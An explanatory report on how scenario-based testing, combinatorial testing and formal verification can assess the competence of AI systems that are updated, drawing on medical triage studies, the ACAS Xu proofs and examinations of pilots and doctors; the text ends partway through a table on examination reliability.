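# Scenario-based evaluation of competence in AI systems that are updated

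## What does it mean to examine an AI system by scenarios, and why do updates matter?

In scenario-based evaluation, examiners place an AI system in a sample of realistic situations, score its decisions, and infer from the scores how it would do in other situations. The method suits systems that work in open-ended conditions, such as an assistant that reads patients' messages or a drone that plans its own route, because nobody can list every situation such a system will meet. Some professions examine people on the same principle. Airline pilots, for instance, have to pass regular check rides to keep flying.

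AI systems pose a difficulty that pilots do not, because developers replace parts of a system after it has entered service. The altered system may decide differently in cases that the old one handled well. If a system passes in March and is updated in April, whether the pass is good evidence about the updated system depends on what changed.

### Inspecting a system or watching it

An assessor can judge a decision-making machine by examining how its developers built it, including the design, code, training data and reviews, or by putting it in chosen situations and watching what it does. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) distinguish process-based evidence, about how a system was developed, from product-based evidence, about what can be demonstrated of the system itself. Product-based evidence includes both test results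 and mathematical proofs about the finished product. Tate and colleagues, who wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, want to combine both kinds of evidence in one argument because they consider comprehensive testing of such systems impractical or impossible.

In ordinary software, a programmer can find the line that approves a refund and read its condition, but a large language model has no such line. Srivastava and Sah (2026) observe in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that assessors mostly cannot inspect the internal reasoning of current AI systems and have to infer it from inputs and outputs. Assessors therefore rely mostly on behaviour, because they have nothing better. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists black-box components, whose workings the tester cannot see, as a problem because they leave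 performance unknown in scenarios that nobody has tested.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, go further, arguing that black-box tests of mission results cannot establish that a system decides dependably. Inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions combine into more states than any test programme can cover, and testers probably do not know how often each combination arises, so they cannot draw a proper statistical sample either. When a decision goes wrong, an outside observer also cannot tell whether the fault lay in the system's perception, reasoning or choice of action. They therefore propose instrumenting the system so that testers can see these internal steps.

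The point about diagnosis is hard to dispute, since a developer has to find a fault before repairing it. The point about sampling is stronger in some fields than in others. A military drone facing an adversary has no record of comparable encounters, whereas a clinic has years of messages from its own patients. Those messages are an imperfect but useful guide to next year's.

### An invented example, and some terms

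In an invented example, a group of clinics uses an assistant built on a language model to sort patients' text messages into three classes: emergency (go to hospital or call an ambulance now), same-day (a clinician must reply today) and routine. The assistant may ask the patient a question first, and it may hand the message to a nurse. The supplier updates the assistant monthly.

The clinics have approved the assistant for English-language messages from registered adults, during hours when a nurse is on duty. The tasks, users and conditions for which a version has approval are its *scope*, which can start small and grow. Tate and colleagues imagine a reconnaissance drone that first gets permission to fly in light wind over flat country, then in stronger wind or among obstacles but not both, and only then in general.

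The *situation population* is all the situations the assistant may meet within its scope, together with how often each occurs. For the clinics, this means many messages about coughs and tablets, some about chest pain, and, very rarely, one that a daughter types on her father's phone because he will not wake up. Two clinics that receive the same types of message in different proportions therefore have different situation populations.

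A *scenario* is a described or simulated situation, with its context and goal, in which the system must decide or act. For example, at twenty to five on a Friday, a man of 58 with asthma writes that his chest has felt a bit tight since lunch, that it is probably the new inhaler, and that he would like to know if it can wait until his appointment on Tuesday. The goal is to get him the right care in time. "List the warning signs of a heart attack" is a test question but not a scenario, because nothing has to happen as a result of the answer. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) propose that examiners also record elements such as the direct and indirect users, the intended outcomes, the expected good and bad impacts and the measures of success, so that others can see what a test covered and compare it with their own.

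*Competence* is the ability to decide acceptably across a stated range of situations, including ones that no examiner has tried. An examiner cannot observe competence directly, so she infers it from a limited number of decisions.

### Knowledge, judgement and the standard for scoring

*Judgement* is the quality of decisions where no simple rule gives the answer, including decisions about when to stop, ask or hand over. It differs from knowing a rule, such as that chest tightness with shortness of breath calls for emergency care. The man with the tight chest has left out facts that matter, such as whether he is short of breath now, and has supplied a comforting explanation. In another message, a woman writes that she has taken more of her tablets than she should have and asks that nobody ring the house, so a rule about urgent contact conflicts with a rule about respecting a patient's wishes.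 A message written half in a language for which the clinics have not approved the assistant should go to the nurse, even if the assistant could classify it confidently.

An AI system can have the relevant knowledge and still judge a case badly. Language models can do well on medical licensing examinations, yet Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, stress that such results do not ensure safe triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They gave 60 written cases, each in 16 variants, to ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In a supplementary set of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the system never underestimated the urgency in 128 responses. The main set contained two emergencies that were dangerous because of where the illness was heading: a worsening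 asthma attack and early diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood. For these, the system recommended a visit within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses, although the physicians had chosen the emergency department. In one asthma explanation, it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor ventilation but then discounted it, so it had the relevant fact and weighed it wrongly. This evidence is narrow, since asthma alone accounts for 28 of the 33 errors.

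Whether a decision counts as an error depends on the *scoring standard*, which is the rule, rubric or expert panel that examiners use to judge it. Tate and colleagues split this standard into three parts, which they liken to an answer key, a grader and a score, and each can alter the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues had told the system to choose one of four letters and not to ask clarifying questions, so it could not get credit for asking, even though that is often the sensible thing to do. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on the reference versions of the same emergency cases. The models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses in the original format, 50% when they answered the same cases in free text, and 21% when they had to answer a patient-style message with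 a single letter.

All of the free-text errors were recommendations to see someone the same day. The four-level scale had no such level, and the graders recorded these answers as "24 to 48 hours". Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and they concede that their design cannot fully separate a change in what the models advise from a change in how graders score the advice. The reply therefore does not overturn the original result for that product, but it does weaken the idea that a model has a single triage error rate, because the rate also depends on the scenarios and the scoring standard.

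When a scenario has no answer key, experts judge the AI system's performance. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), instructors watch an AI agent through three half-hour simulations and grade each competency on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then weighs the reports, and the agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

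### Versions, updates, drift and chance

An examination tests a *version* of an AI system, which is one fixed configuration of the model, instructions, tools, settings and surrounding software. Examiners often test less than that. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, lists evaluating the model instead of the whole system among the main limits of present practice. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, make a practical case for testing the whole system, because prompt formats, settings and the software that lets a model use tools all influence the score and are therefore part of what the examiner measures. Safeguards are part of the system too. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe a patient with suicidal thoughts for whom ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 variants without laboratory results, but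 in none of the 16 that included normal results. A test of the language model alone would not show whether the banner appears.

An *update* is any change that produces a new version, whether or not the underlying model changes. Types of updates differ mainly in who makes the change and who learns about it.

| Kind of update | In the invented patient-message assistant |
|---|---|
| New model weights (the numbers that training sets) | The supplier swaps in a newly trained language model |
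| Changed instructions | A manager adds a line asking for fewer same-day classifications in the flu season |
| New tools or data sources | The assistant gains access to patients' medication lists |
| Changed safeguards | The supplier tightens a filter that intercepts messages about self-harm |
| A supplier's undisclosed change | The company that hosts the language model alters it and keeps the product name |
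| Learning during use | The assistant stores nurses' corrections and consults them for later messages |

When a change is undisclosed, the clinics do not know when to repeat an examination. When a system learns during use, there is no single date for repeating it, because every stored correction makes a slightly different system. Tate and colleagues conclude that the test phase may never end for systems that learn in the field. The effect of other kinds of update on behaviour has to be measured, since the size of a software change does not reliably predict it.

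Results can also become outdated while the version stays the same. A new virus arrives, a neighbouring clinic closes and its older patients move over, or people discover that the words "chest pain" bring a faster reply. This is *drift*, a change in the world around an unchanged system, though engineers often say that the model drifts. Srivastava and Sah argue that such changes make evidence about a system age. They include changes in the people who work with it. For example, insurance underwriters who rely on a recommendation engine for ten years lose the independent judgement that the engine was once compared with. A nurse who has seen the assistant get a thousand messages right may likewise check the next one less carefully.

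Chance may also lead one version to decide the same scenario differently on two occasions. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. El Filali and Bedar point out that even a change of processor can alter the output. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran a single asthma case 25 times per model, with identical wording and a letter required as the answer. GPT-5.2 chose correctly 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times. At 4 in 25, one of two single runs would be right and the other wrong about 27% of the time. An examiner who ran the case once before an update and once after could easily report an effect of the update where there was none.

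An average success rate doesn't show this variation. El Filali and Bedar give the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time. If the runs are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, and the probability that it succeeds in all three is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The 97% figure matters to a programmer who can pick the best of three drafts, but a patient who sends one message gets one classification and can't choose among several.

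### Three inferences

An examination records how one version of a system handled particular scenarios on particular days. To approve the patient-message assistant on that record, the clinics must generalize from the sampled scenarios to the whole population of situations, from the test to real use, and from this month's version to next month's.

A study by Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, resembles the invented example and shows how the inferences can fail. The researchers, several of whom work for the health company Waymark, took 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled whether each message contained a hazard. The researchers also had 41 cases that physicians had scripted. Hazards were present in 65.9% of the scripted cases and 8.2% of the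 real messages.

That difference in the mix is enough to invalidate an inference from sample to population. On the real messages, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 gave the right label 1,647 times (82%) but missed 116 of the 165 hazards. If hazards had been as common as in the scripted set, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have produced about 49% correct labels. An overall score is meaningful only for a stated mix of situations, and it shows very little about how well a system handles rare dangers.

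Reweighting can correct a wrong mix of scenarios, but not scenarios that differ in kind from real cases. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 22 of the 27 scripted hazards (81%) and 30% of the real ones, while GPT-5.5 caught 85% and 32%, respectively. The patients wrote more simply and far more colloquially than the physicians had imagined. Choong and colleagues suspect that unrealistic scenarios explain part of the general gap between laboratory results and performance in actual use. This study is consistent with that, although 27 scripted hazards is a small sample and the clinics' patients were not typical even of Medicaid patients.

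Updates make it harder to infer a system's competence from tests of an earlier version. Srivastava and Sah hold that a test is no longer current evidence once developers have retrained the system. Applied strictly, that rule would discard a great deal of evidence, since consecutive versions usually share most of their parts. Still, the old result can't be assumed to hold for the new version, and repeating the old test may not be enough to establish whether it does. Basu and colleagues also tried the models with retrieval, which shows the model eight similar, already labelled messages before it decides. This report treats that as an update with a new data source and unchanged weights. On the scripted cases, both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 now caught all 27 hazards, though they still raised some false alarms. On the real messages, the number of hazards caught fell from 49 to 36 for Claude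 and from 53 to 43 for GPT-5.5, with fewer false alarms in both cases, while a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, went from 3 to 4. The confidence intervals for the declines overlap, so the loss is less certain than the absence of any gain. Examiners who repeated only the scripted cases after this update would have recorded an improvement in all three models.

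## Why not test every case or prove the system correct?

*Exhaustive testing* means testing every possible input or every combination of conditions. If the clinics could run their assistant on every message it might ever receive, they would have no sampling error, because they would not need to generalize from a sample. They also would not need to know how often each situation occurs, because a system that handles every case acceptably has a failure rate of zero in any mix of cases. After an update, they could run everything again and get a complete list of *regressions*, the cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

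### The arithmetic of testing everything

Suppose the clinics describe each message by 20 factors, such as the patient's age group, the main symptom, how long it has lasted and who is typing, and allow five values for each. That gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. At a thousand tests a second, testing each combination once would take about 3,000 years, but the supplier updates the assistant every month. Somebody would also have to decide the right answer for each case.

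Patients could describe each combination in countless ways. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts that are exactly 20 tokens long, and about 10²⁸² possible sequences of three such messages. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that checking whether a property holds for all texts up to some length can require a number of queries proportional to the number of texts. This is the worst case for a checker with access only to inputs and outputs, because any text it skips may be the one that fails.

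Nearly all of these texts are gibberish that no patient will send, but nobody has a list of the sensible ones. Testers who choose which texts to run are therefore testing only a sample. Random output adds another problem, because a system that passed on every text could still fail when it received one of them again.

### Covering combinations of a few factors

*Combinatorial testing* covers every combination of values for a few factors at a time, rather than for all factors together. Each test sets a value for all 20 factors, so it covers 190 pairs of values. Covering all 4,750 pairs therefore takes at least 25 tests. Testers use software to build a *covering array*, a list of tests in which every pair, or every triple, appears at least once.

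| What the tests cover (20 factors, 5 values each) | Value combinations to cover | Fewest tests that could suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,750 | 25 |
| Every triple | 142,500 | 125 |
| Every group of four | 3,028,125 | 625 |
| Every group of six | 605,625,000 | 15,625 |
| Every full combination | about 95 trillion | about 95 trillion |

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimate that real arrays may need two to three times as many tests as this minimum. For 20 inputs with ten values each, the minimum for pairs is 100 tests, and one tool produced an array of 180.

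The method works if faults depend on few factors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. Any set of tests that covers all pairs of values will trigger it. If no fault in a program needs more than six conditions, covering every combination of values for any six factors finds every fault that exhaustive testing would find, provided that each factor has a small set of values and the order of events does not matter.

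Kuhn and his co-authors used fault records to count how many conditions it took to trigger real failures. Of 342 recall reports for medical devices, 109 had enough detail for this count. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in those 109 reports, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure needed more than six. Nor did any failure need more than a handful of conditions in 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data. Testing all pairs of input values worked less well on the Remote Agent, a planning program that ran on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. It detected over 80% of two types of flaw in the planner but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interfaces.

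These figures may slightly overstate how well the method works. They exclude two thirds of the medical recalls for lack of detail, and complicated failures are probably the hardest to describe. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, so testing can be "effectively exhaustive" within reason, though it isn't guaranteed to find every defect.

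### Do learned systems fail in the same way?

The NIST studies examined programs that people had written line by line. A fault in such a program often appears only when a few conditions in the code are met, so there is good reason to expect that few factors will trigger it. A neural network's output, by contrast, can depend on all of its inputs at once. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks across several datasets and designs learn strong interactions among few inputs and among very many, but only weak ones in between. If failures followed the same pattern, covering groups of six would catch many of them but miss those that depend on most of the input. However, the study measured how inputs jointly influence outputs and did not count the conditions behind failures, so it casts doubt on the rule without refuting it. *TestifAI* (2026) also treats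 it as an assumption that few factors cause most failures when testers apply the method to deep learning.

Some failures of AI products do fit the rule. The missing crisis banner in ChatGPT Health depended on two conditions, and a test of all pairs would have exposed it if the testers had thought to include laboratory results as a factor. *M³-Test* (2026), which applies covering arrays to systems that answer questions about images, points out that the choice of factors determines what a covering array guarantees. If testers treat the altered image and the altered question as two factors, covering all pairs means running every image with every question. If they split each alteration into a type and a strength, a much shorter list of tests also covers all pairs, but it guarantees less.

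Factors with many values pose a related problem. Testers have to group the values into classes and assume that if the system handles one member of a class correctly, it handles them all. That assumption is often reasonable for altitudes but much less so for patients' messages, where a change of wording alone can matter. For example, the assistant may sort one message describing a man in his fifties with asthma and a tight chest correctly, but wrongly sort another that gives the same combination of values in different words.

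*Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) argues that combinatorial methods can add confidence in autonomous systems, where many conventional methods fit badly. That seems right. A covering array is a good way to avoid missing a combination when choosing scenarios. But the share of its tests that a system fails isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use, because the array gives rare and common combinations similar weight.

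### What the ACAS Xu proofs established

*Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification for all inputs in a stated set. It can cover infinitely many inputs without running them one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes and were exploring replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

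Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Since distances and angles vary continuously, the system could still give a wrong advisory at values between those tested. Katz and colleagues looked for such errors.

1. They wrote each property as inequalities. One property takes encounters in which the other aircraft is directly ahead, defined by a range for each input, and requires that "clear of conflict" never wins.
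2. They turned the property round and asked the solver, a program called Reluplex, to find an input within those ranges for which "clear of conflict" does win.
3. The solver treated the network as a set of equations. Each of the 300 hidden nodes computes a weighted sum, passes it on if it is positive and outputs zero if it is not. Once the solver has settled which of the two happens at every node, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and a standard algorithm can solve them. Trying every setting could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, so Reluplex puts off the choice and splits a node into its two cases only when it has to.
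4. The search either produced a counterexample, ran out of time, or ruled out every possibility. In the last case, the property holds for every input in the region.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one. Of the 171 checks, 130 produced a proof, 36 produced a counterexample and 5 timed out. One property took about 110 hours of computing across the networks.

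Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated the property that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so the fault was in the specification. The remaining counterexample was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining the network.

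These proofs cover only single advisories and assume correct sensor readings. They do not establish that two aircraft will miss each other. Katz and colleagues also concede that their solver rounds numbers as it calculates, so the proofs are not guaranteed to be correct.

### Network sizes and properties in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition, which gives a fairly good idea of what the tools can currently verify. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the ACAS Xu networks are still among them.

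| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about advisories, over ranges of five inputs |
| Text filter (safeNLP) | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the same class |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within fixed bounds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
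| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if selected pixels, from one to all 150,528, change slightly |

Being on this list doesn't mean that any tool has proved the property. The best tool settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082, but VGG16 and the vision transformers were in a separate track. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. A large network can be manageable if the region of inputs is tiny, whereas the vision transformers, which use the same type of architecture as language models, had to be cut down to two or three layers for the competition. These reduced versions label only about 60% of images correctly even without any disturbance.

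The text filter is closest to the clinics' problem, since one of its two versions sorts medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a very small network then classifies the list. The proof covers only the small network, not the language model that produces the numbers, and it doesn't cover a paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box.

By 2026, the range of properties researchers could specify had grown faster than the range of systems they could verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. That year's competition introduced a specification language that can describe several networks in one property. In principle, an engineer could use it to state that an updated network never gives a less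 urgent class than its predecessor. The engineer would still have to express this as mathematical relations between numbers, and a tool would have to prove it.

The tools also make mistakes. In 2025, three of the seven ranked tools gave 62 wrong or unsupported answers in the main track, although 55 came from a tool whose author does not claim its proofs are sound. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one computer and satisfied it on another, because the machines rounded differently. The 2026 organisers responded by checking counterexamples in a fixed software environment, but they acknowledge that results in borderline cases can still depend on the details of the calculation.

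Proofs about language models themselves remain very narrow. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reaches the scale of GPT-2, a model from 2019, but at that scale it verifies only how the model closes quotation marks. The proof covers a component that the researchers built, not the mechanism the original model had learned. It holds for a declared set of prompts, and the paper includes a counterexample from outside that set.

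### Judgement has no complete specification

The main obstacle for the clinics is specifying what to prove, and larger computers and better solvers would not remove it. A proof needs a written property, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The obvious property for the assistant is that it never classifies an emergency as routine. To prove this, somebody would first have to define mathematically the set of messages that describe an emergency. A formula that picked out exactly those messages would be a perfect detector of emergencies, so the clinics could install it instead of the assistant.

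Some partial specifications are worth having. The clinics might require that the system never mark a message containing the words "can't breathe" as routine. But such rules mostly cover work that needs no judgement, and they can conflict in the cases that do need it, such as that of the woman who has taken too many tablets and wants nobody to ring the house. Experienced clinicians can say what should happen once they have read her message, but they could not have written a rule in advance for every such message. This is why examiners use expert panels to score scenarios.

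Experts also get specifications wrong. ACAS Xu has only five numerical inputs and five possible outputs, yet one property in ten misdescribed acceptable behaviour on most of the networks the researchers tested. A specification of good triage would surely contain more such errors.

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), which discusses systems built from several machine-learned models, observes that engineers have long built software that works reasonably well even though the specifications of its components are weak or partly wrong. They do this by testing the assembled system, because checking the components one at a time is not enough even for traditional software.

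Tate and colleagues are more optimistic about proof. In an appendix to their framework, they call formal methods the only way to verify future autonomous decision-making robustly, and they see where to apply them as the open question. The competition results give more reason to ask where formal methods can be applied than to believe they are the only way. Tate and colleagues also count *statistical model checking* as a formal method. In this method, testers simulate a system many times and estimate how often it meets a property. This is a form of sampling, so showing that failures are very rare takes a very large number of failure-free runs.

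### Where exhaustive checks are worth doing

Exhaustive methods work well on small parts of a system that have a clear rule. Suppose a short piece of ordinary code stands between the clinics' assistant and the patient. It receives the assistant's classification, which has three possible values, and four yes-or-no facts: whether the sender is a registered adult, whether the message is in English, whether a nurse is on duty, and whether the self-harm filter has intercepted the message. The code releases the classification only if all four facts allow it and otherwise passes the message to a person. A computer can test all 3 × 2⁴ = 48 combinations in less than a second.

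The result guarantees, with no sampling error, what the code does with the information it receives, but not that the information is right. If the language detector mistakes a half-Polish message for English, the code will release a classification that it should have held back.

The same approach suits other fixed limits on actions, such as a maximum dose, a spending cap or a boundary that a drone may not cross. Tate and colleagues describe monitors that watch a running system and switch to a safer alternative when it approaches a limit. They add that the monitor and its switching logic must be verified too. Developers can also confine a system to decision paths that people have approved beforehand. Alp explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that testing remains central for aircraft makers, but they may show compliance for some design features by analysis,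 inspection or system architecture.

The 48-case check does not depend on the language model, which is its best property for a system that changes every month. It covers every classification the assistant can produce, so the guarantee still holds if the supplier replaces the model, as long as the code and the three classes stay the same. If the supplier adds a fourth class, there are 64 combinations, and the clinics have to run the check again.

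A proof about a learned component covers one particular set of weights, so it doesn't apply once the component is updated. When the ACAS Xu developers retrain a network to remove a counterexample, they have to check all its properties again, even those it satisfied before, because the new weights may violate them. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* requires new certificates even when only the set of prompts changes. Repeating a proof can be quick once the property has been written down. The 2025 competition allowed just under two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem, whereas the original runs had taken from seconds to days. A change of processor may also require a new check, because a different machine can round the same calculation to a different answer.

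## How well do sampled scenarios measure judgement in people?

Examiners have to sample scenarios because neither exhaustive testing nor proof can settle whether a system will judge well. Examiners in aviation and medicine have tested people this way for decades, and researchers in both fields have studied how well a good result predicts performance in situations outside the examination.

### How airlines check their pilots

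A pilot in Europe may fly an airliner only with a valid *type rating* for that kind of aircraft. *FCL.700 Circumstances in which class or type ratings are required*, in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's licensing rules, gives the steps.

1. The pilot completes a training course for the aircraft type.
2. She passes a theory examination. For aircraft that need two pilots, it has at least 100 multiple-choice questions.
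3. Within six months of starting the course, she passes a *skill test*, in which an examiner watches her fly, usually in a simulator.
4. The rating normally lasts one year. To extend it, she passes a *proficiency check*, a repeated examination that pilots must pass to keep their approval.
5. If the rating lapses, a training organisation assesses whether she needs refresher training. She then has to pass a check before she can use the rating again.

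Pilots also have to keep flying between checks. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guide *What to do if your rating is about to expire* lists a minimum of ten flights on the aircraft type while the rating is valid, or one flight with an examiner.

In the traditional check, the examiner works through a standard set of manoeuvres, so pilots know roughly what to expect. Regulators now allow an alternative called *evidence-based training*. In 2015, EASA published guidance that let airlines use it alongside the traditional checks, and later rules let it replace them. The training topics come from studies of accidents, incidents and recorded flight data. Airlines adapt example scenarios to their own routes and aircraft, using their own safety reports and flight recordings (EASA, 2021). Instructors grade nine competencies, such as decision-making and workload management, on a scale from 1 to 5.

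The UK CAA's *ORO.FC.231 Evidence-based training* requires at least six modules over three years. Pilots complete at least two modules while their rating is valid, three months or more apart. Each module begins with an evaluation, in which the crew flies a scenario resembling an ordinary airline flight and the instructor assesses all the competencies. The crew then trains on set manoeuvres, followed by further scenarios that address the needs the evaluation revealed. A pilot who performs below the minimum level may not continue flying for the airline. Pilots also have a separate evaluation on a normal flight in a real aircraft, usually every year.

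No airline has enough simulator hours to present every malfunction. The British rules therefore classify demanding malfunctions by five characteristics: how immediately the crew must act, how complex the problem is, how far control of the aircraft degrades, whether instruments are lost, and how much the crew must do to manage the consequences. A pilot who has managed one malfunction proficiently counts as proficient in others with the same characteristics. Software testers make a similar assumption when they group values into classes and test one member of each. The assumption is practical, but experiments with pilots give some reason to doubt it.

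### Familiar emergencies and unexpected ones

Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots tested whether other airline pilots could apply what they had practised for their checks (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013). *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes the experiment. The researchers gave 18 pilots three emergencies in a simulator: a stall, in which the wings lose lift; wind shear, a sudden change of wind, near the ground; and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot met the emergencies both in the form familiar from training and in a less predictable form.

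All 18 responded correctly to the familiar versions, so an examiner who used only those would have had no reason to fail anyone. They often struggled or made critical errors with the unfamiliar versions. They also responded more slowly after a surprising event, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*.

Casner and his colleagues did not report checking how surprised the pilots were. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out this gap in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, and their experiment isolates surprise better. They gave 20 airline pilots a briefing and some practice in recovering from stalls, then put each pilot through the same stall twice. In one test, the pilots knew the stall would come when they passed a landmark. In the other, they believed the experiment had moved on to sensory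 illusions, and the stall began while they were rating how sick they felt. The researchers varied which test came first.

| Step in the recovery procedure | Pilots who did it when they expected the stall (of 20) | Pilots who did it when they did not (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Pushed down promptly and long enough to avoid late or repeated stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
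| Used the trim control to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

When surprised, 14 pilots completed fewer steps and none completed more. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although some of this delay probably came from looking away at the sickness scale. Landman and colleagues could not train the pilots to full proficiency, so they cannot rule out that better-trained pilots would resist the effect.

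All 20 pilots nevertheless recovered without a dramatic loss of height, and none came near a critical safety limit. Most of them did badly under surprise if they are scored on following the official procedure, but they all passed if the standard is a safe recovery. An examiner has to choose the standard before the test, because either could be defended afterwards.

Both experiments were small, but they compared each pilot with himself, so differences in talent between pilots cannot explain the results. When a pilot expects a stall, the check measures whether he can carry out the right procedure. In an ordinary flight, he must first recognise the stall, and much of the judgement is in recognising it. The results cast doubt on the British rule on equivalent malfunctions, because Casner's pilots did not reliably transfer their skill even between two presentations of the same malfunction, which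 should be easier than transferring it to a different one. Neither experiment tested evidence-based training, whose more varied scenarios might reduce the problem.

### Examining doctors case by case

Medical schools and licensing bodies test candidates with the *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE), which educators in Dundee developed in the 1970s. Candidates rotate through a series of rooms, called stations, and spend the same short time in each. Many stations have a *standardised patient*, an actor who has learned to present the same complaint and give the same answers to every candidate. One candidate might have eight minutes to find out why a woman has headaches while another examines a man's knee. An examiner marks each performance against a checklist, gives an overall rating, or does both.

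The older alternative is the long case, in which a candidate deals with one patient at length. It can show how a doctor manages the whole of a patient's problem, but the result depends heavily on which patient the candidate gets. *A Comparative Analysis of Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs)* reports a mean of 75.6 for students who took an OSCE and 62.0 for those who took a long case, and treats the difference as evidence for the OSCE. But a higher average could mean only that the examination was easier. The paper also says the OSCE produced a greater spread of marks, although its own figures show a smaller spread for the OSCE (5.28) than for the long case (5.82).

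A better argument for many short cases is *case specificity*, the finding that a doctor's performance on one case poorly predicts performance on the next. This is unsurprising for medical knowledge, since a doctor may know a lot about asthma and little about rashes, but more surprising for communication, which looks like a general skill. *Assessing clinical communication skills in physicians* used a checklist of 13 communication items at every OSCE station. The items agreed well with each other within a station, but scores on each item were very inconsistent across cases, so a doctor could do well on an item with one patient and badly with another.

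Some of that inconsistency came from examiners' errors in marking the same items on different cases, so the study doesn't prove that the doctors' performance varied as much as their scores. But the source of the inconsistency makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust a score from a single case.

### The number of cases an examination needs

*Generalizability theory* is a statistical method for working out how far a score depends on the candidate and how far it depends on the particular cases and examiners. In its simplest form, it gives this formula:

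reliability = person variance / (person variance + error variance / number of cases)

*Variance* is a measure of spread. Person variance is the spread between candidates' true averages, which are the averages they would get over all the cases the examiners could have set. Error variance is the spread from everything else that affects a score on one case, such as a candidate happening to know the illness or meeting a strict examiner. Averaging a candidate's scores over several cases divides the error variance by the number of cases, provided that the errors are independent. Reliability ranges from 0, when scores differ only by chance, to 1, when they differ only because the candidates do.

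Suppose one case has a reliability of 0.1. If person variance is 1, error variance must be 9, because 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. For a reliability of 0.8, a common target for important examinations, the error variance, now 9 divided by the number of cases, must be 0.25, because 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The examination therefore needs 36 cases, which would take six hours at ten minutes each.

| Reliability of one case | Reliability of ten cases | Cases needed for 0.8 | Cases needed for 0.9 |
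|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 10 | 21 |

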